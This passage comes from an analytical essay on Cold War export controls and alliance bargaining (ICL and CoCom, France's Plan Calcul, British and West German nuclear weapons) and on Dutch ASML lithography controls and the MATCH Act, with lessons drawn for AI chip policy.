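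Two of the four were ICL 1906As for the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, which then had the world's most powerful particle accelerator. The institute already had an IBM 1800 that CoCom had specially authorised. In 1970 the United States vetoed the British sale because the machines contained American components and because it was unsure whether the institute had military connections. The *Daily Express* called the decision "intolerable".

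On 16 March 1971 Heath, who had replaced Wilson, appealed personally to President Nixon. He reminded Nixon of a conversation at Camp David, in which Nixon had said that such a sale mattered much more to Britain's smaller economy than to America's and had promised to look on it favourably. Nixon agreed eight weeks later, on condition that Britain support "tight controls" on computers and technology when CoCom next reviewed its lists. British officials had wanted to use that review to remove as many items as possible.

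The sales were modest. Holland (1970), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9*, valued four System 4 installations at nearly $5.7 million, then about £2.4 million. By early 1971 the Soviet Union and its partners had agreed to model their new computers on IBM's range, so ICL had lost the larger prize that Wall described. According to one cutting in the CIA's file, ICL's sales in Eastern Europe were falling partly because this choice had led customers there to want IBM machines. ICL lost time and goodwill because of CoCom, but it might have lost much of this market to IBM anyway.

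### Did Washington make concessions to keep Britain in CoCom?

According to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, a summary of historian Frank Cain's research in British and American archives, the United States had to let Britain sell its slower computers to the East to keep Britain engaged with CoCom. The United States strictly controlled faster computers.

The 1969 understanding fits this reading well, since it promised Britain components for all but the most powerful machines. There was also some risk that Britain would leave. Harold Macmillan had considered it in 1959, when he was prime minister, and Wilson was willing to at least discuss a sale without American consent.

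But the British threat was weaker than it sounded, because British officials wanted CoCom to survive. They expected that, without it, every Western government would help its own exporters undercut the others. One official wrote that "we cannot assume that others would be as scrupulous as ourselves". If the Americans knew this, they did not need to concede much. The Americans apparently regarded Britain as their "most reasonable 'adversary'" in CoCom, in the words of another British official.

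The Serpukhov case also does not fit Cain's argument neatly. The 1906As were large machines, and ICL's most powerful computers were then comparable to IBM's, so Washington was not simply approving slow computers and blocking fast ones. Cain considers Heath's reminder to Nixon crucial. That makes the outcome look like a personal favour as much as a policy, although Nixon would have had more reason to grant the favour if he cared about keeping Britain in CoCom.

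American companies were selling to the East too. In February 1970 *The Times* reported rumours that Burroughs had sold Moscow five computers that were larger and faster than any the West had sold there before. Washington eased its own export controls that year. What looks like a concession to Britain may therefore have been partly a general loosening that American exporters also wanted.

The United States held more firmly to its limits on know-how than to its limits on products. In 1971 the British electronics firm Ferranti wanted to build a factory in Poland to make integrated circuits. The United States refused, although British officials considered the production methods nearly obsolete in the West. Ferranti warned that it might give up microelectronics, with the loss of 1,500 jobs in Lancashire. The British government was itself divided, because its Ministry of Defence agreed with the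 Americans about the risk. Cain's reading is most convincing for products, and even there the United States treated the limit on speed as negotiable.

### The computers France could not buy

Washington refused sales to France because it did not want to help President Charles de Gaulle build a nuclear force under French control, not because of the Soviet bloc. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (April 1964) required officials to prevent the sale of equipment that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French nuclear warheads and missiles, or that would make the United States look like a major supplier. The policy exempted countries that assigned their nuclear forces to NATO, as Britain did, and required officials not to interfere unduly with non-strategic cooperation.

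Computers were hard to classify under this policy because the same machine could serve physicists in civilian research and weapons designers. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk considered two pending computer sales to France alongside a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. He wanted to approve the uranium because the United States had promised it in a 1959 agreement and would seem to be breaking its word if it refused. No such agreement covered computers, and Rusk thought the main issue was whether blocking the sales would slow the French programme enough to justify interfering in private trade. He did not yet make a recommendation on the sales.

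France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, was interested in two new lines of very fast computers, Control Data's 6000 series and IBM's 360/95. According to *Les supercalculateurs*, a historian's lecture on supercomputers in France (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), Washington refused an export licence in May 1965.

The refusal was one reason de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a national computing programme, in 1966. Another was the American company General Electric's takeover of Bull, a leading French computer maker, a couple of years earlier. The plan created a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), at the end of 1966.

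The embargo eased for civilian scientists in October 1966, when the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed that the French atomic energy commission (CEA) could buy large American computers for its civilian work but not for its weapons division. The CEA received a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. Washington agreed to this in the same year that de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command. Competition from French computers cannot explain the agreement, because the French computer maker CII did not yet exist. The weapons division remained under embargo, but France still tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

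### What the Plan Calcul produced

According to Mounier-Kuhn, the plan's main goal was a medium range of business computers, and its project for a very large machine, the P4, was "very vague". The plan did not aim to replace the machines that Washington had refused. The Iris 80, the larger computer that CII developed, was roughly at the level of an IBM 360/60, well below the Control Data 6600. Customers who needed the fastest machines continued to buy American ones. In 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country in Europe.

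CII gave France computers to sell, and France was bolder than Britain in selling them. The French government asked CoCom to let CII export computers to Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Romania and manufacture them there. It went ahead in Romania without CoCom's approval, whereas Wilson's government had only discussed acting without approval.

*Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the programme's archives, explains why CII had trouble surviving without state support. The government wanted to create an ordinary industrial business and avoid an "arsenal" system, in which the state pays for a product, directs its development and buys the result. It ended up doing all three. A company that depends on official orders can survive as long as the government is willing to pay, but CII also had to compete in business computing with IBM, which could spread its costs over a world market.

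CII then looked for partners in Europe and in 1973 joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a venture called Unidata. Two years later the French government abandoned this approach and approved a merger between CII and Honeywell Bull, the Paris-based subsidiary of the American company Honeywell. Honeywell had taken over General Electric's computer business. Time magazine noted that it was the second time in two decades that an American company had taken over a French computer firm. Political support had also weakened. De Gaulle had left office in 1969, and his Gaullist successor, Georges Pompidou, died in 1974. The next president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, came from another party and had less reason to protect de Gaulle's project.

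### Kissinger and the CDC 7600

The CEA's weapons division still wanted a faster American computer. Nixon had become more willing to help the French nuclear programme, and in 1971 he loosened the restrictions on computer exports as part of a secret aid effort. In 1973 Robert Galley, who had run the Plan Calcul in its first years and was now defence minister, went to Washington to ask for more help. *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, the Wilson Center's introduction to the declassified documents, describes how Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to make Galley "drool" while giving him little for the time being. Kissinger hoped to use nuclear help to tie France closer to the United States and to discourage European governments from uniting against it.

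In 1974 Kissinger told the French that Washington would sympathetically consider a request for a CDC 7600, Control Data's successor to the 6600. The Pentagon also indicated there would be no problem, and France ordered the machine. But when Control Data applied for an export licence in July 1975, officials in other departments held it up. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt explained in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that those officials' only guidance was the 1964 policy and the Debré-Fowler agreement, both of which ruled out the sale. They did not mention Nixon's 1971 decision. IBM was also angry, because the government had told it that such sales were forbidden.

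Lodal and Sonnenfeldt suggested approving one large computer and letting France choose the supplier. Other officials wanted France to do something in return, such as signing the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that a single computer would be enough to get such a concession. Kissinger rejected their proposal to ask for President Ford's approval, and in November the French were still asking about their order.

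By May 1976 Kissinger had come round to the sale. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he advised Ford to approve it as an exception and leave the 1964 policy in place. The French weapons programme was so advanced that a refusal would slow it somewhat but not stop it. Refusing would also offend the French government, which cared greatly about the project, and might push its scientists to combine several less advanced American computers they already had. Kissinger also feared that a refusal might reverse France's recent moves towards closer military cooperation and towards testing its nuclear weapons only underground. Approval might win French help in tightening the rules on exports of sensitive nuclear technology. At the time, France was selling Pakistan a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, over American objections.

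Kissinger wanted Ford to hold back the good news until after satisfactory talks with Giscard, who was about to visit Washington. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum, so it is better evidence of Kissinger's reasoning than of American policy.

### What each industry gained

Britain's computer industry won the country exceptions and some bargaining power. Washington had a reason to negotiate with a country that made large computers and wanted to export them, and the 1969 understanding gave ICL a more secure supply of American parts. But using those parts also let the Americans veto the Serpukhov sale, and Heath had to promise support for strict controls in exchange for two computers. Britain's bargaining power also depended on keeping up with the technology. By the early 1990s British supercomputers had fallen behind, and the United States and Japan negotiated the export rules for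 supercomputers with each other and only consulted Britain.

French industry gained less. CII gave France computers that it could sell to Romania without CoCom's approval, a small but real form of independence, but French weapons scientists still depended on American suppliers. France's bargaining weight in 1976 came from its nuclear programme, which had made progress despite the embargo and left Washington with less to gain by refusing exports. This supports the idea that an ally's new capability matters when it replaces what the patron can withhold, as the French bomb programme did in part and CII's Iris 80 did not.

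### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

Britain's experience with components is the closest parallel to the current situation. ICL designed its own computers but still needed American permission for some sales, as many foreign makers of chips and chipmaking machines do today. The Plan Calcul also resembles many current sovereign AI programmes, in which governments pay for national projects while the most demanding users keep buying American hardware.

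A national computer maker today would start from a weaker position than ICL did. Around 1970 ICL's best computers were about as good as IBM's, but American companies now design most of the world's AI chips, and few allies have anything comparable. ICL also did not control a chokepoint, because IBM, CII and Japanese firms were all ready to sell to the same customers. ICL's experience is therefore a poor guide to the Netherlands, which does control one.

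The trade is also larger now. During the Cold War, governments could argue over two computers for one institute, and officials could inspect them after delivery. Today, advanced AI chips are sold by the thousand, smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, and customers can rent computing power from chips in another country without importing any. Washington cannot handle this trade through letters between leaders, so it relies more on general rules and on the companies that sell the chips.

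CoCom also gave its members a regular place to bargain. Britain could ask for exceptions there, trade its support in one negotiation for a licence in another, and count on Washington's wish to keep the committee together. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot serve as that forum for controls on China, so an ally that objects to American rules has to bargain with Washington directly.

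## Nuclear weapons in Britain and West Germany

In the 1960s the United States could refuse to supply France with the fastest computers, but it could not stop France from building a nuclear bomb. Britain had already built its own, while West Germany showed interest in having one but eventually gave up the idea. Political scientists have studied nuclear weapons more closely than any other capability that allies gained or failed to gain, so Britain and West Germany offer the fullest evidence on whether an ally with a powerful new technology stops deferring to the United States.

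### What a bomb might change

*Nuclear Reactions* (Bell 2021) studies how states change their foreign policy after they acquire nuclear weapons, and distinguishes six kinds of behaviour that the weapons can make easier or less risky.

| Behaviour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Aggression | Pursuing existing goals more belligerently |
| Expansion | Taking on new interests or allies |
| Independence | Acting in ways that an ally opposes or does not support |
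| Bolstering | Strengthening commitments to junior allies |
| Steadfastness | Standing more firmly against challenges to the status quo |
| Compromise | Giving ground more readily |

A state's circumstances determine which of these uses it finds attractive. Britain in the mid-1950s faced no serious threat of invasion, had the United States as a senior ally, and was losing power relative to its rivals. Bell therefore expects Britain to have used the bomb for independence, bolstering and steadfastness. The argument for independence follows from the autonomy-security trade-off, since an ally that can deter an attack by itself needs less protection and so has less reason to give up autonomy for it.

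British leaders had thought this way from the start. Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, despite a wartime agreement to share the technology. That year, after talks with his American counterpart, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, demanded a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack flying on top of it". Others feared that American troops might leave Europe, or that in a war American bombers would not give priority to the Soviet targets that most threatened Britain. They also hoped that a British bomb would give them more influence in Washington. Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, warned that the Americans would never fully share their work on hydrogen bombs unless Britain had something of its own to show.

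### Britain before and after 1955

Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, but Bell looks for changes from 1955, when Britain's new Valiant bombers could first reach targets in the Soviet Union. Bell compares crises in the Middle East, where Britain was still the strongest power and often disagreed with the United States.

| Crisis | American position | What Britain did |
|---|---|---|
| Iran nationalises a British oil company, 1951 | Opposed force | Gave up a plan to seize the refinery |
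| Egypt demands that British troops leave, 1952–54 | Refused to join the talks and pressed Britain for concessions | Agreed to leave on terms it had resisted |
| Saudi forces occupy the Buraimi oasis, 1952 | Wanted arbitration | Accepted arbitration |
| Arbitration over Buraimi fails, 1955 | Still wanted arbitration | Expelled the Saudis without telling Washington first |
| Egypt nationalises the Suez Canal, 1956 | Opposed force | Invaded, then withdrew under American pressure |
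| Rebels threaten the Sultan of Oman, 1957 | Worried, but did not actively oppose Britain | Sent forces with little consultation |
| Jordan's king asks for help, 1958 | Would not send troops, but helped with logistics | Sent forces without American troops |

Iran and Suez are the two most similar cases. In both, the local government nationalised an asset that Britain considered vital to its economy, and Washington advised against force. In September 1951 Britain could have launched an operation to seize Abadan, then the world's largest oil refinery, within twelve hours of a decision. But Clement Attlee's cabinet decided that it could not risk a break with the United States over the issue.

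In July 1956 President Eisenhower told the prime minister, Anthony Eden, that it was unwise even to contemplate force against Egypt. Eden went ahead, and on 24 October British, French and Israeli officials met secretly outside Paris and agreed that Israel would attack Egypt, giving Britain and France an excuse to seize the Suez Canal. British and French troops began their assault on 5 November and accepted a ceasefire the next day. The United States then demanded a complete withdrawal. With the pound under heavy pressure, the Americans sold sterling and withheld financial help until Britain announced in early December that it would leave. Eden resigned soon afterwards.

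Bell argues that the Suez crisis still counts as evidence of independence, because the relevant change is Britain's willingness to defy Washington at all. That is a reasonable measure of British intentions, but the crisis also shows that the bomb had replaced only one of the things Britain got from the United States. Britain had its own deterrent, but Washington applied pressure through the pound.

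### Did the bomb cause the change?

Bell acknowledges that the evidence from the crises is correlational but offers some reasons to suspect a causal link. During the Suez crisis the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at a missile attack on Britain and France. The French, who had no nuclear weapons, told Washington they could not rule out an attack, while British intelligence judged the threat a bluff. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, had told the Americans beforehand that Britain knew its actions might lead to atomic war. Years later Harold Macmillan cited Khrushchev's threats during Suez to explain to President Kennedy why Britain wanted its own nuclear force.

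France is also the best evidence against Bell's explanation. It joined the invasion despite American opposition and without a bomb, so an ally did not need one to defy Washington. Britain's capability was still limited, since its air force did not drop a live nuclear bomb until October 1956. When Eden told his cabinet in October 1955 to stop waiting for American agreement, the reasons he gave were Britain's dependence on Middle Eastern oil and its longer experience in the region. By then Britain had gained little from deferring to Washington over Iran, Egypt and Buraimi, which might have been enough to change its policy.

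Eden had also replaced Churchill as prime minister in 1955. Bell doubts that this explains much, because as foreign secretary Eden had carried out the earlier, more cautious policies and had been readier than Churchill to give up the Suez base. The crises after Suez are less informative, because Washington gave some help in Jordan and did not actively oppose the operation in Oman. Only Buraimi and Suez involved open defiance.

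Britain's troop cuts are easier to trace to the bomb, because officials gave it as their reason. Britain's armed forces fell from between 800,000 and 850,000 people in the early 1950s to 520,000 by 1960. Britain planned to defend its allies in Asia and the Middle East with nuclear strikes instead, and promised Australia three squadrons of nuclear-capable bombers in an emergency while it cut its garrison in Malaya. In Europe, Britain wanted all of NATO to rely more on nuclear weapons. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, called relying totally on nuclear retaliation unacceptable and wanted European countries to provide more troops. NATO kept its strategy, but Britain got its allies to accept a cut of 31,500 troops on the continent, about a third of its force there. This independence from the United States was less dramatic than at Suez but more lasting.

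Bell finds no increase in aggression. Britain took part in an average of 2.6 confrontations involving threats or force each year in the decade before 1955 and 2.3 in the decade after. Michael Cohen disputes this finding in *Correspondence* (2016), an exchange in *International Security* about *Beyond Emboldenment* (Bell 2015), which made an earlier version of the argument. Cohen objects that the six behaviours are hard to tell apart in practice, and that Bell's own evidence shows the bomb led Britain to authorise aggression, at least for limited aims and over a short period.

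Bell classifies Suez and Buraimi as steadfastness rather than aggression because Britain was responding to someone else's challenge. But one of Bell's signs of aggression is a greater tolerance for escalation in an existing dispute, and the expulsion of the Saudis from Buraimi fits. Counting confrontations cannot show whether Britain became more aggressive, because a country can get into the same number of disputes and behave more violently in each. For alliance politics, the label matters less than the fact that Britain acted against American wishes, which neither Bell nor Cohen's objection puts in doubt.

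### American missiles and renewed dependence

Bombers became easier to shoot down, and Britain could not afford to develop every new system itself, so it turned to the United States for missiles. At Nassau in 1962, Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines. That spring, his adviser McGeorge Bundy had said the administration would much rather see Britain join a single NATO nuclear force under American control. Macmillan told Kennedy that Britain did not want to be "just a clown, or a satellite". The compromise assigned the British missiles to NATO but let Britain use them independently when its "supreme national interests" were at stake. A 1982 agreement on the Trident missile, which Britain still uses, followed the same pattern.

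Britain decides when to fire its missiles but relies on the United States to supply them. Of the two European allies with nuclear weapons, only France can maintain them without American technology (Lanoszka 2018, *Atomic Assurance*). In Defense One's *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship*, Jamie Kwong of the Carnegie Endowment argues that without American help, Britain would have had to pay far more to remain a nuclear power, perhaps more than it could sustain. The United States also benefits, because British scientists review the work of American nuclear laboratories, Britain contributes to the cost of Trident, and Moscow has to consider a second government that could order a nuclear strike. Kwong expects that if the relationship broke down, Britain would probably restrict American use of bases such as Fairford and Diego Garcia.

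The bomb gave Britain something to bargain with, much as Cherwell had hoped. But a capability built to avoid dependence can create new dependence when the next generation of the technology costs too much to build at home.

### Threats and promises in West Germany

West Germany had stronger military reasons than Britain to want a bomb, because it bordered the Soviet bloc. Many scholars argue that it held back because American protection made a bomb unnecessary. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) argues that protection was not enough. An exposed ally can never be sure that its protector will still be there in ten or twenty years, so it will want its own weapons as well as a guarantee. To stop it, the protector may also have to threaten to leave if the programme continues and promise to stay if it ends. The threat works best on an ally that depends heavily on the protector's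 forces.

In October 1954, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons on West German soil, as part of the agreements that let the country rearm and join NATO. The promise did not cover weapons that West Germany might develop elsewhere or receive from an ally. In 1956, press reports that American military leaders wanted deep cuts in their forces alarmed Adenauer, and in 1957 and 1958 his government discussed developing nuclear weapons jointly with France and Italy. Charles de Gaulle ended those talks when he returned to power.

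Washington tried to meet the West German demand in other ways. It stationed nuclear weapons in the country, trained West German troops to use them in a war, and proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet carrying nuclear missiles with crews from several NATO countries. In January 1963 Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle, who wanted Europe to rely less on the United States. The Kennedy administration responded by threatening to reconsider its military presence in West Germany. The West German parliament ratified the treaty only after adding a preamble that reaffirmed the country's ties to NATO. In August West Germany signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

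President Lyndon Johnson later abandoned the Multilateral Force, and West German interest in nuclear weapons revived. In November 1969, West Germany finally signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

In *Article Review 50*, Miller (2016) accepts the main argument of Gerzhoy's article. West Germany still wanted a bomb despite having a formal treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops and access to American nuclear weapons, perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever made. This was not unusual, since by Gerzhoy's count 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

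Miller points out that Gerzhoy does not specify how many troops or how much consultation an ally needs to feel secure, and that the Multilateral Force suggests some share in controlling the weapons mattered too. Miller also asks why an ally would start a programme if it could foresee the threats. One possible answer is that Washington had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s, so West Germany may not have expected such harsh pressure.

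The revival of interest after Johnson's decision means that reassurance contributed to the outcome, and this history doesn't show how much the threats would have achieved alone. The change of government is another possible reason West Germany signed the NPT. Willy Brandt became chancellor in October 1969 and signed the treaty a month later as he sought better relations with the Soviet bloc. American pressure may have closed off the alternatives by then, but Brandt was also more willing to sign than his predecessors. Korda (2018), in a study of American alliances in *The Nonproliferation Review*, concludes that guarantees alone or threats alone are likely to push an ally into hedging.

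### South Korea and the wider record

Lanoszka is more sceptical that a threat of abandonment can solve a problem caused by fear of abandonment. Allies judge an American guarantee mainly by the conventional troops in their territory, and a large unilateral withdrawal, or even the prospect of one, can lead them to consider building their own bomb. Gerzhoy would answer that the threat is conditional, so the ally can remove it by giving up its programme. That works only if the ally believes the American promise to stay, which it has begun to doubt.

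South Korea shows how this can go wrong. Between 1974 and 1976 the United States forced it to abandon a weapons programme and ratify the NPT. Jimmy Carter then promised in his presidential campaign to withdraw American ground troops. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States give his country the same "nuclear umbrella" as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Carter eventually dropped the plan, but South Korean violations of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s.

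Lanoszka therefore concludes that it is easier to deter an ally's interest in nuclear weapons than to eliminate it once it exists. South Korea is the usual example of successful American pressure, but it was an easy target because its programme was not very advanced. Once a programme has started, the United States can best apply pressure through the ally's economic and technological dependence, since this does not make the ally feel more exposed to attack. Without that dependence, the United States will have trouble getting a credible renunciation.

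Miller and Lanoszka disagree about how far the South Korean episode influenced other countries. Miller argues in other work that US pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s made the threat of American sanctions credible and deterred later programmes. Lanoszka replies that Washington applied the pressure quietly, so other governments may not have noticed, and that both countries later resumed their nuclear efforts. Counting the states that sought nuclear weapons does not resolve the disagreement. Of the about 30 states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half were aligned with the United States, but the United States had more allies than the Soviet Union, and many of the aligned states that considered nuclear weapons gave up.

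### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record suggests that when an ally stops depending on the United States in one area, Washington can still use its dependence in another. Britain had its own bomb in 1956 but needed American help to support the pound. An ally with a good AI model today may still need American chips, cloud services or troops, and Washington can choose which to use as pressure. Lanoszka's point about technological leverage applies especially well to AI, because allies depend more on American technology in AI than they did in many nuclear programmes.

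Britain's missile arrangement also illustrates what "sovereign" can mean for AI. A government can run an AI system on its own territory and under its own orders while depending on a foreign supplier for the next generation of hardware. This gives the government some freedom, since the supplier cannot veto each use. An ally that rents the system over the internet has less freedom, because the supplier can cut off access directly.

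The analogy fails because AI models lose their value faster than nuclear weapons. A small nuclear arsenal can deter invasion even if a rival has far more weapons, and a missile can stay in service for decades with maintenance. AI has no comparable level of capability that is enough for deterrence regardless of what rivals have. Newer models overtake older ones within months, and keeping up requires more imported chips. A national model may still be good enough for translation or government paperwork, but it does not protect a country from attack, so it cannot replace an American security guarantee as a bomb partly can. This is a reason to expect AI to give allies less independence than nuclear weapons gave Britain.

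Washington's aims differ too. It wanted West Germany and South Korea to have no bomb at all, so it mattered a great deal whether it acted before a programme began. It does not generally object to allies building data centres, and American companies profit when they do, but it wants to control who else gets the technology and how allies use it. Lanoszka's finding that prevention is easier than reversal therefore has little bearing on national AI programmes, though it may apply to a cut-off of chips or models. Once an ally has started to doubt its American supplier, a promise to restore supply may not persuade it to stop looking for another.

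## The Netherlands and chipmaking machines

Allies buy from American suppliers in most parts of AI, but American companies depend on the Netherlands for chipmaking machines. Dutch influence in disputes over AI comes almost entirely from one company, ASML. Dutch governments still went along with most of what Washington asked about sales to China between 2019 and 2024, and did not openly resist until 2026.

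### What the machines do

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns, so chipmakers can fit more circuitry onto each chip. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the best of these, called immersion machines, shine the light through a film of water to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

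ASML does not sell EUV machines to China. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia) reports that American officials worried in June 2026 that one might have reached China, but that ASML denied shipping one. Chinese chipmakers instead use DUV machines, most of which also come from ASML, and expose each wafer several times. SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips this way.

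The method is slow and wasteful. Only about 40% of the chips on a wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks the Chinese firms cannot shrink their circuits any further with the machines they have. In 2024, however, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, predicted that they could get from today's 7-nanometre chips to 5 and perhaps 3 nanometres, but at a cost that would make no economic sense. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

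The machines also need constant maintenance, so ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese factories to calibrate equipment and replace worn parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) forecasts a milder effect, with the share of usable chips starting to fall after 12 to 18 months.

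ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop running, because most of the service engineers are Chinese and could change employers. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. The lasers in a DUV machine, for instance, come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan, though a Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes. China has no good replacement for the lithography machines themselves.

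### From a blocked sale to a Dutch licence

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece, adds that the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale itself, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo went to the prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed and the machine never shipped. The piece argues that private pressure works better than legislation, so it may make the episode sound neater than it was.

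The Dutch government followed the US here without signing an agreement or passing a law. It made its most important concession of the dispute through a decision on a single licence, under existing rules.

The Biden administration then negotiated a deal with the Netherlands and Japan to limit China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment, and in 2023 the Dutch began to require licences for ASML's NXT:2000 series of immersion machines and anything more advanced. The Dutch government bargained over the scope of the controls, which left out older immersion models and did not stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. It has since tried to lead within the European Union by persuading other members to adopt the same controls, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by POLITICO. This is slow work because national governments in the EU set export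 controls, while the European Commission runs trade policy.

In October 2023 the United States bypassed the Dutch government and began restricting shipments of two of ASML's older models, the 1970i and the 1980i, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from two governments, according to the Croatian news site tportal, which drew on Reuters.

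The Dutch government ended that arrangement in September 2024 by requiring its own licences for both models. The new rule copied the American wording on lithography and came one day after the US Commerce Department updated its rules. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, described the decision as a matter of Dutch security and said that technical progress had made these exports riskier. ASML told its shareholders that the Dutch government would take over responsibility for the licences from the American government.

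The Dutch government had followed the US in substance, since the two models needed a licence both before and after the change, but it now had the right to decide each application. The change also helped the US, because the rule no longer depended on a few American parts inside a Dutch machine.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in April 2026. Its main Senate sponsor is Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican. The bill describes a diplomatic agreement as the best way to align allies' controls and sets a deadline for reaching one.

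| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce and State departments must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Open talks with every ally that makes the covered machines |
| 60 days | List the covered machines and Chinese factories |
| 90 days | Tell Congress which allies have not yet adopted the controls |
| 150 days | Certify that each ally has matched the American controls, or that talks have failed |
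| Up to 240 days | Make that certification, if they have used a one-time extension |

The departments can extend the deadline by up to 90 days only if the ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt the controls. Some accounts put the deadline at eight months instead of 150 days, which is consistent with 150 days plus the full extension, or 240 days. The deadline in the House version is also 240 days, according to Amuse on X.

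To match the American controls, an ally would have to require licences to export the covered machines anywhere in China and refuse to grant them as a matter of policy. The only exception is for existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies. The covered machines include every immersion DUV machine, several kinds of etching and deposition equipment, and any other tool that Chinese firms cannot make in comparable quality and in sufficient volume, which the bill sets at 75% of demand. The ally would also have to refuse licences for almost anything going to SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the chipmaker Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers, and their affiliates and partners.

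Servicing has a very broad definition. It covers repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting, and even passing on good maintenance practice.

If an ally refused, the Commerce Department would have to impose these controls on the ally's exports itself. It could claim authority over practically every machine on the market, because the bill, like the BIS rules of December 2024, covers any machine that contains a chip made with American technology. It could also restrict components for foreign machines. ChinaTalk notes that if ASML disobeyed, Washington could fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

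An ally could still regain its authority later by adopting equivalent controls. Commerce could then lift the American ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. The Netherlands made much the same exchange in September 2024, when it adopted American restrictions and regained the licensing decisions, but Congress would now decide in advance what an ally had to adopt.

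The administration would have some room to delay, because Commerce would not have to act against an ally until both departments had certified that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would materially undermine American national security. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has told parliament that if the bill passes, the Netherlands will ask the administration not to enforce it.

### The American case

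The sponsors mainly object that allied firms do business that American firms have had to give up. The American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even equipment of types they could no longer sell there. The US government imposed its own limits first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up, and many in Congress think the two countries have had long enough. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the bill's stated goal is to close gaps that also put American producers at a disadvantage.

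The servicing gap matters more because Chinese companies have already bought so many machines. They spent more than $13 billion on DUV equipment between 2024 and early 2026, and IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough to expand for three years. A ban on new sales would therefore have little effect on those two companies at first, but a ban on servicing would affect the machines they have already installed.

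The sponsors also say Chinese firms buy equipment for older factories, where controls are looser, and move it to advanced ones. This is why the bill names companies instead of individual plants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has replied that Europe's export controls work and that "there is no leakage". This does not answer most of the American complaint, because ASML legally sold and serviced most of the machines that worry Congress, under Dutch rules that Congress considers too loose.

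Opponents of the bill argue that it would help China learn to do without ASML. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking equipment market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up this shift. A lithography veteran cited by Hindustan Times expects that a servicing ban would lead to a Chinese lithography firm getting the machines. The firm could then hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

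John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend. He told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing will build its own industry whatever happens, and will use ASML's machines to do it before pushing the company out of the market. The two sides disagree about whether Chinese toolmakers would have grown as fast without export controls. Bernstein's figures cannot settle this, because the controls and Beijing's industrial policy tightened over the same years. ASML also has an interest in its side of the argument.

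### The Dutch campaign

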